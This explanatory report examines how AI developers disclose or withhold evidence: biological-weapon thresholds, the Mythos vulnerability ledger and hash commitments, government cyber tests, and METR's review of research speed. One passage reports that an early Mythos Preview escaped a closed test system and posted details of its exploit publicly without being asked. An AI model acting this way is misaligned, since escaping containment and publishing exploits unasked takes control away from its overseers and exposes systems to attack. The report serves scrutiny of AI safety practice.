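An isolated network gives stronger protection because its computers have no connection to the internet, but it slows down people who need outside software and data. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that by October the company had built prototypes, mostly to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It had put less work into the physical security that such networks would need, but it planned to move some of the systems that run its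 models into isolated environments soon.

None of these measures would necessarily have prevented the March leaks, because the staff involved were allowed to upload website files and release software. A publishing system that kept files private by default would have protected the Mythos draft. An automatic check for source maps would probably have caught the Claude Code mistake.

Tighter access can also weaken the safeguards. If only three people may see K's biological results, the engineers who build its filter know that the model crossed a threshold, but not which stage of virus production it made easier. They may spend months blocking questions that any textbook answers and miss the dangerous ones. The staff who write K's risk report can repeat the testers' conclusion but can't check it.

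The developer could avoid much of this by setting different rules for different layers. All staff could know the verdict, the filter team could see the prompts and the dangerous stage, and only the virologists would need the full plan. Anthropic is fairly open with its employees about at least one document, its safety roadmap. It redacts the public version, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid helping attackers, but shares the full text with all full-time staff, the board and the trust that helps to oversee the company.

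Wide access can also expose a bad redaction. Before Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report, it gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft omitted or over-redacted anything. According to the model's review, the company had removed every detail of an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have published a more general description. A reviewer with only the redacted draft could not have made that criticism.

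## The biological weapons thresholds of 2025, announced with part of the evidence

Little has leaked about how far AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, and most of what outsiders know comes from the developers' own announcements. Two important ones came in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards against biological weapons. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs programs for its user, with similar safeguards. Both companies published their conclusions and many of their test scores, but not the material an outsider would need to check them.

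### What the two companies claimed

Anthropic's safety policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, adds tighter security for the model's weights and filters that block help with biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for these protections if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

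Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without claiming that the model could do this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". In its announcement, Anthropic added that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required the protections, and that it might remove them if the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic's policy requires the stronger safeguards until the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, so doubt was enough to trigger them.

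On 17 July, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. But its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it believed that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold.

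Public accounts soon omitted this caveat. Fortune (2025) reported that the classification meant the model could give novices meaningful assistance. Even Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, left the caveat out. *GPT Agent is standing by* quotes a post in which he called the agent the first model "we classified as 'High' capability for biorisk".

Suppose that model K's developer sets its threshold at tripling novices' success. A trial finds that K multiplies their success by 2.5, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 3.4. The best estimate is below three but the true figure could be above it, so the trial neither shows that K crossed the threshold nor rules it out. A larger trial might settle the question. A result of "not ruled out" therefore depends on the quality of the test as well as on the model, and a careless trial with five volunteers would produce that result for almost any model.

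Anthropic designs some tests to rule an ability out and others to rule it in. For its long virology tasks, it set thresholds for both before reaching a verdict. A score below 50 per cent would rule out the dangerous ability, a score above 80 per cent would rule it in, and anything between would call for more testing. Anthropic reported in the Opus 4 system card that the model scored 83 per cent on one task, above the rule-in threshold, and 72 per cent on the other, with five attempts at each. Other results were weaker. For example, Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the threshold of 27. Anthropic cited these mixed results as the reason for its cautious verdict, but did not explain how much weight each test carried.

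### Anthropic's weapon-planning trial

Anthropic also tested how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten participants, recruited through two outside firms, had up to two days to write a complete plan. One group could use only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

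The internet-only group averaged 25 per cent, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released alongside Opus 4) averaged 42 per cent, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic calculated the "uplift" by dividing each model group's average by the internet-only group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out ASL-3. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

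Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass. If the internet-only group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the uplift would have been 2.86. In a group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower would have made that difference. Anthropic reported margins of 13 points either side of both averages but did not explain in its account of the trial what they measured.

The trial could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but it could not have shown that a model had reached the upper bar. When the comparison group averages 25 per cent, a fivefold uplift requires a score of 125 per cent. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.

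Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker guide to danger than real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and laboratory skill. Even so, Anthropic was the only one of seven companies for which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial.

### OpenAI's expert tests

The biological tests in OpenAI's capability assessment used question sets and experts. In one, ChatGPT agent had to correct errors in 108 published laboratory protocols. OpenAI gave the same questions to 19 scientists with PhDs, whose median score was 42 per cent. ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median scientist. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than its predecessors, though all the models beat the average human score of 40 per cent.

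SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biological tests, found a clearer advance. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison shows what web research added but is weak evidence of the agent's general ability. Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. It was better than earlier models at finding obscure publications and at combining background knowledge, experimental design and practical advice in one answer.

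OpenAI then asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that would not refuse their requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience would gain the most, while beginners would still need practical skills and judgement. The agent also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The exercise collected informed opinions about novices but did not compare novices with and without the agent, so it could not produce a figure like Anthropic's 2.53.

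### What they published and what they held back

| Layer | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI on ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Names and short descriptions of the biological tests | Names and short descriptions |
| Verdict | Published | Published |
| Scores | Many published; some results and thresholds withheld as sensitive; nuclear results withheld | Many published; no score at which a model becomes "High" |
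| Elicitation | Outline only: no safeguards, added tools, repeatedly revised prompts | Outline only: special training, supporting software, prompts |
| Test material and output | No sample weapons questions, grading rules or participants' plans | No sample questions, full grading rules or transcripts in the capability assessment |

Anthropic gave its complete assessment to the outside partners that tested the model. It withheld the details of the attacks that worried it most "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". The US National Nuclear Security Administration ran the nuclear weapons tests and gave Anthropic only high-level results and guidance.

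Developers also keep test questions secret to keep their tests valid, apart from any concern about misuse or competition. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model can recall the answers. OpenAI noted that one of its question sets remained valid because nobody had published it.

Readers can't tell what a score measures without seeing the tasks. Anthropic described its 33 weapons questions as covering specific steps towards a weapon. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that this description doesn't show whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan.

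The grading rules matter even more for the planning trial, because a plan that lacks a dozen minor details and a plan that lacks one essential step could both score 63 per cent. The published average does not distinguish between them. A reader also has to trust Deloitte, which graded the trial, wrote the 33 questions and supplied specialists for the red-teaming.

Transcripts would show whether a poor result came from the model or from the way people used it. OpenAI disclosed in its card that partway through SecureBio's testing, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores on two tests fell below o3's. Readers therefore know to discount those scores, but without transcripts they have no way to find a similar fault that the testers missed.

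### STREAM and the reporting tiers

In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, the reporting standard that would have developers print a censored sample question. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's ability, how the model scored, how people scored, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

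In the last and most demanding group, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they wrote this down beforehand. For Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to say which combination of scores would have led it to declare the threshold crossed. Developers should also report how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

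STREAM lets a developer omit a hazardous detail if an independent body has seen it and vouches for it in the report. Anthropic partly met this condition by sharing its full assessment with partners, but it didn't publish a statement from any of them. Such a statement would have let the public know whether the withheld results supported the conclusion.

McCaslin and colleagues criticize developers for presenting their tests in the style of scientific papers while often omitting basic details of method. Some developers report only tests of models with safeguards in place, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses the safeguards. The researchers single out Anthropic's planning trial as valuable, but warn that its value may be limited if outsiders can't examine how the company ran it.

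Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, then applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria in their comparison went entirely unmet. None of the reports printed a sample question, described elicitation in full or stated what would have disproved its conclusions. On its best-reported test, Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, while Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19. The three companies were among the most open at the time, and they published their reports before STREAM existed.

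The study also shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI's o3 report said that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test where the model picks one right answer from a list. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, where the model must find every right answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that the easier one might hide an improvement. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests.

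The Frontier Model Forum had published its reporting tiers in March 2025, before any of these reports. They divide the material as follows:

- **Public:** the research question, the field, the general method, who took part, which models the testers used, sample tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- **Trusted experts, governments and other developers:** full descriptions of the feared attack, detailed methods, detailed interpretation and elicitation.
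- **Private:** specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private question sets.

The tiers justify withholding much of what Anthropic and OpenAI left out, including the detailed methods of human trials. Once a model crosses a threshold, they let a developer limit what it publishes to little more than the overall level of risk. But they don't justify leaving out sample questions, because the Forum recommends publishing one from each question set, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all helped found the Forum, so they can't easily argue that a censored sample question is too dangerous to print.

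Neither document does much to make human trials more transparent. STREAM's first version covers only question sets and similar benchmarks, and the Forum would share the detailed methods of human trials only with trusted experts or keep them fully private. This gap will matter more as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Once every new model scores high on an easy test, the test can't show whether any of them is dangerous or safe. Developers then have to rely on human trials, whose methods outsiders are least likely to see.

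### The case for announcing early

Anthropic argued that acting before it was sure let it develop and refine its safeguards before it needed them. It also found that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to determine whether they have crossed it. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or release it with weaker safeguards.

The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they can do. A developer that wrongly activates its filters will block some legitimate biology questions, but can switch the filters off later. If it wrongly leaves them off, someone may obtain a plan like K's, which no later correction can undo. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence. OpenAI's point about small steps is also persuasive, because if a developer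 compares each model only with the one before, every gain can look minor and nobody ever declares that a threshold has been crossed.

When a developer announces early that a model has reached a threshold, as OpenAI did with High for ChatGPT Agent, whether the model truly reached it matters less to outsiders than whether the filters work. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, observed that OpenAI was for the first time claiming a system was safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. The public learned only in August 2026 that Anthropic's new filters had not run on its contractors' conversations for the first eleven months.

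The case for acting early is strong, but it doesn't justify publishing less, because a developer that acts on weak evidence can say how weak that evidence is without helping an attacker. Both companies did this in their main claims, and Anthropic could safely have also explained how it weighed its tests against each other.

### How a threshold can move

A developer can easily move a threshold it hasn't explained, either by rewording it or by changing how it measures. Outsiders who compare versions can see new wording, but usually not a change in measurement. Deloitte updated its rubric between Anthropic's trials of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and regraded Sonnet 3.7 at an uplift of 1.53. Anthropic disclosed the update but not what had changed, so readers can't tell whether the new rubric made the 2.8 threshold easier or harder to reach.

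OpenAI has described its own threshold in two ways. According to BGR, it said in June 2025 that a High model could help novices with basic training to create "biological or chemical threats". A month later, the agent's system card referred to "severe biological harm", which sounds like a higher bar. The difference may be loose paraphrase, since OpenAI presented both as descriptions of the same threshold. It later treated its next main model, GPT-5, as High on the same precautionary basis.

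Anthropic made a more significant change in 2026. By then, its policy had separate thresholds for known weapons and for novel ones, which could be worse than anything in existing arsenals. The novel-weapons threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, but in the August 2026 risk report it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in the same report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to distinguish that statement from an admission that the models had crossed the threshold.

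There are reasonable grounds for the change. "Significantly help" is vague enough that a good library might qualify. The published results also lend some support to the verdict under the new wording. hugobowne's *RSP Evaluations*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants using that model in a virology trial still averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an earlier model, and that none produced a complete protocol. According to hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, the model also over-engineered its plans and struggled to tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. A model with those faults would be a poor substitute for an expert but could still help significantly.

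thezvi considered substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario, but worried that Anthropic would now ignore other routes to a novel weapon. He expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to modify the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. If he is right, the thresholds tell outsiders little about what a company will do, and its judgement in the moment tells them more.

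Anthropic publishes its thresholds, so people noticed the change when they compared versions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the policies of twelve developers and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. When a company doesn't log its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

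A developer could remove much of the suspicion at little risk. Whenever it rewrites a threshold, it could publish the old and new wording side by side and say how it judges each current model under both. If K crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the public would learn this from the developer without learning anything about how to make a virus.

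## Claude Mythos Preview: thousands of software flaws announced and withheld

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws. It withheld nearly all the details but promised to publish them later, so outsiders have been able to check some of its claims. The details of a software flaw, unlike K's virus plan, lose most of their danger once people have installed a fix. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2025 that their models might have reached biological thresholds, neither set a date for publishing the evidence it withheld.

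### What Anthropic claimed and what it showed

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Anthropic engineers with no security training set it to work overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* pointed out that the test left out some of Firefox's defences and that the successful attacks tended to rely on the same two flaws.

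Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave early access to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing. At first the partners had to keep their findings within the programme, but in May Anthropic changed the terms to let them share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public (Quartz, 2026). *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more members in June.

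Carlini and colleagues explained only a few flaws in full. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let a stranger crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took about a thousand attempts and cost under $20,000. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which the researchers acknowledged was not critical. Both programs are open source, so a programmer could read the code and confirm these accounts.

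The researchers withheld the rest because more than 99 per cent of the flaws had no fix yet. Security researchers normally tell a program's makers about a flaw in private and give them time to repair it before publishing. But withholding the details left readers with little evidence for the word "thousands". Claude rated the flaws' severity, and expert contractors had reviewed only 198 of the reports, agreeing exactly with Claude's rating in 89 per cent of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if that rate held for the remaining reports, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. They conceded that withholding details made some claims "difficult to verify", and published hash commitments for 15 documents so that readers could check them later.

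### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code. The same document always produces the same code, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its code, or to find two documents that share a code. In April, Anthropic used SHA-3, a public standard, to produce codes of 56 characters.

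Suppose that model K finds a flaw in an invented email program, Postbox.

1. The developer writes a secret report: "K found a flaw in how Postbox 4.2 opens attachments, 3 March."
2. It adds a random value, a string of 32 random characters that it also keeps secret.
3. It puts the report and the random value through the hash function together, and publishes the resulting code, which begins 9c41.
4. In June, after Postbox's makers have released a fix, the developer publishes the report and the random value. Anyone can put them through the same function and compare the result with the code from March.

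If the developer had changed the date to 1 March, or substituted a more impressive flaw, the codes would not match.

The random value stops strangers from guessing the report. Someone might suspect that the report says "K found a flaw in" followed by the name of one of 10,000 popular programs. Without the random value, a laptop could hash all 10,000 sentences in about a second and find the one that matches the published code. If each of the random value's 32 characters can take 16 values, there are 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible random values to try with each sentence.

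According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the sealed reports behind its later commitments include a technical description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a code for the exploit file. The page lists no random value, but someone who doesn't already know the flaw is very unlikely to guess the whole report word for word.

A matching code proves that the developer had the exact document when it published the code. Evidence of the publication date has to come from someone else, such as a reader who saved a copy of the page. Anthropic warns that the commitment dates in its records can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the code.

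The code doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, or that a model found it. Carlini and colleagues noted that the sealed files "could be empty". Even after a developer opens a report, readers have to test the flaw or trust someone who has. They also can't assume that the opened reports are typical, because a developer could seal a hundred and open only the best five. It could also seal two contradictory verdicts, "K crossed the threshold" and "K did not", and later open whichever suited it.

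To guard against this, a developer can list all its commitments publicly and account for each one. Anthropic started such a list, its disclosure ledger, in May 2026, and says it never removes a code. It marks some entries as withdrawn, for example because the flaw was already known or because an edit to the report produced a new code. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, readers see only the code and the date. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 245 withdrawn entries about five months after the launch, compared with 202 marked as fixed.

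Hash commitments could also help with the biological thresholds. K's developer could publish a hash of its threshold and scoring rules before the tests and reveal both afterwards, which would show that it had not moved the threshold to fit the result. It could also publish a hash of the virus plan, but it could never make the plan itself public, so only a trusted inspector could check the plan against the hash, in private.

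### Deadlines that depend on the developer

Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the documents behind the 15 codes within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting each flaw to the software's makers. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August. The period starts only when Anthropic reports the flaw, so a flaw still waiting to be reported has no deadline.

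In June, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic's policy was hard to follow. Anthropic promised in one passage to release details after 90 days or once a fix was out, whichever came first, but said in another that it would generally wait 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details. The first passage may refer to a brief notice and the second to a complete report, but the policy also allowed extensions and exceptions.

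By 9 June, ten findings had passed 90 days without Anthropic revealing them. Even with a 45-day extension, it should have revealed them by 24 July, but it did not update the ledger until late August. An exception may have applied, but unrevealed entries don't include a reason for the delay, so outsiders could not tell an exception from a missed deadline.

The limits will be much shorter for flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a default of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or until a fix is released if that comes sooner. After a fix is released, the company will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

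### What the ledger shows so far

The table compares the figures from the ledger's launch, as Garrity and the Cloud Security Alliance reported them, with the latest ones from Anthropic (2026). The figures cover open-source software and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
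| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, the flaws had also received 733 public identifiers in the catalogues that security staff use to track known flaws. One flaw can have more than one identifier.

The November figures support Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of real flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 94 per cent of them real, although those include some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers may never fix. The evidence on severity is weaker. Among the 1,868 findings for which Anthropic compares ratings, the firms rated 189 critical, well short of the thousand in Anthropic's April estimate, and 1,222 high. Their ratings matched Claude's exactly 88 per cent of the time, about as often as the contractors'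 had in April. The firms had not yet seen most of the possible flaws, and the April estimate also covered commercial software, which the ledger leaves out. But Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look worst, so those not yet reviewed probably include a smaller share of critical ones.

Maintainers, who know how people use their software, often rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent, by Garrity's count. Anthropic attributes the difference to projects' own severity rules, which Claude can't see. Those rules may account for part of the gap, but they also mean that the April announcement used "high-severity" differently from how many maintainers would.

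The ledger has contained errors. In the late-summer version, the summary gave 421 fixed flaws, while the list beneath it showed 202. Outsiders could find this mismatch only because Anthropic had published both numbers. In November the company lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates, and it disclosed the correction.

Few of the flaws have a fix, because people have to do most of the work. A security firm reproduces each flaw and writes a report, and then a maintainer, often a volunteer, repairs the code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described this human work as the new limit on progress. Most of the known flaws were therefore still dangerous to describe in November, so Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the details still applied.

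Keeping the details secret doesn't stop other people from finding the same flaws. At least 18 of the revealed flaws had a fix before Anthropic reported them. The start-up AISLE found and repaired one in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. In June Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its queue at the pace so far. Hostile researchers with similar models could find many of the same flaws in that time.

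The model itself can also reveal a secret, and a nondisclosure agreement offers no protection against that. Anthropic's researchers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to try to break out of a closed test system and send one of them a message. It did so, then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked.

### Official tests of Mythos and its successors

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview in April. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. It was the first model to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that the institute thought would take a person 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah,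 2026) reports that in May a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a simulation of industrial systems that the first version had failed to complete.

The April results showed that Mythos could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once given access. Nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. The tests were also separate from Anthropic's list of flaws, so they did not show how many of those flaws were real.

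Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its conclusion about finding flaws was less certain. In April and May, public reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations rose to well over twice their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. At curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

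OpenAI's next models produced stronger results. The top level for hacking ability in its safety policy is "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end, given only a general goal. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached this level, the same wording Anthropic had used about biology. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that OpenAI had decided by early September that Astra was Critical. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November.

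On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported an outside test of both models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took five hours.

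The institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's rating. The results bear mainly on the second route to Critical, because the models devised new attacks on a hardened network when given a general goal. A test on one simulated network can't show whether the models could defeat many real systems. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the institute's other caveats: OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended.

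Even so, the institute's test is better evidence than a developer's own announcement, because OpenAI did not design it and the institute published its own mistake. But the institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without safeguards only because OpenAI allowed it to. The institute has not yet run Zero Energy on other developers' models. Private testers also withhold details. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a flaw that the model found in "a common browser" without naming the browser.

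### A warning that also advertises

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically and that the company was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's review suggests he was too certain of this, although Epoch AI shared some of his doubts.

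A warning that an AI model is dangerous can attract customers, though a similar warning about most other products would put them off. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos's hacking ability emerged from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Customers pay for those same abilities, so a warning that Mythos is good at hacking also implies that it is good at the work they want done.

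Anthropic may also have lost little by holding the model back, and it would have had reason to limit access even if the model had posed no danger. Understanding AI noted that the company was already short of computing power and probably could not have served Mythos to everyone. Anthropic charged partners five times the price of Opus 4.6. The restricted launch also gave rivals less chance to study the model, though two of them, Google and Microsoft, were among the partners.

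Anthropic explained why it had spoken publicly about the model in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models within six to 18 months. "The security industry needs to understand that these capabilities may come soon," he said. The company had briefed American officials and was giving $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic also could not have kept the model secret, because its draft announcement had leaked in March.

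Graham's forecast held up well, since OpenAI rated a model Critical within five months. Organisations without access to Mythos could also act on the warning, for instance by installing fixes faster. That is a good reason to publish the verdict, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic needed to publish a count of thousands before outsiders had checked more than a small sample. The company could have announced the number its contractors had confirmed and raised it as reviews came in, without helping attackers.

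This kind of secrecy carries a different risk from redacting an embarrassing passage, because a developer may gain from making an ability sound more impressive. Withholding the details keeps them from attackers, but also from critics who might show that the claim was too strong. OpenAI has the same incentive to exaggerate, because it offers approved security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests, and a Critical rating is a sign to them that the model is worth having.

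### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had faced the same accusation seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible paragraphs of text, but published only a small version. It said people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or abuse. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

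OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. They built it from the published description with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November, nine months after the announcement, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

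Understanding AI considers the 2019 fear overblown. The delay may still have been reasonable, since OpenAI could not have recalled the model if the fear had proved right. But OpenAI had no clear way to test its prediction, because nobody could measure the harm an unreleased model would have done. Anthropic's claims about Mythos are easier to check, because maintainers can confirm that a flaw exists and the ledger gives outsiders a running count of the fixes.

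The two secrets also failed in different ways. Two graduates with a modest budget could reproduce GPT-2, but only a few companies have the resources to build a model like Mythos, so Anthropic's lead depended mostly on how quickly its rivals advanced.

In 2020 OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, through an online service and did not release the weights. It said this made misuse easier to stop and that the income would pay for its research.

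## The redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed, and Parliament's request to see it

The speed of a developer's own research is much harder to check than a published software flaw, because the evidence consists of internal training records, unreleased models and the opinions of staff. Anthropic gave METR, the model-testing organisation, access to much of that evidence for eleven weeks in 2026. METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In December the company refused to show the redacted material to a committee of the British House of Commons.

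Research speed matters for safety because AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. If each model speeds up development of the next, everyone who has to test models or prepare for them has less time. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, in which AI improves itself with little human help. Anthropic says the danger of disclosing a finding about speed is that other developers would learn how to go faster. Unlike K's virus plan, such a finding can't hurt anyone directly.

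Before METR's assessment, outsiders had little beyond Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Redwood Research had complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic seemed to be claiming a fourfold gain without making clear what it meant or how carefully it had surveyed its staff.

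In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that the danger from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

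### Eleven weeks inside the company

The new assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". The access included measurements from the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

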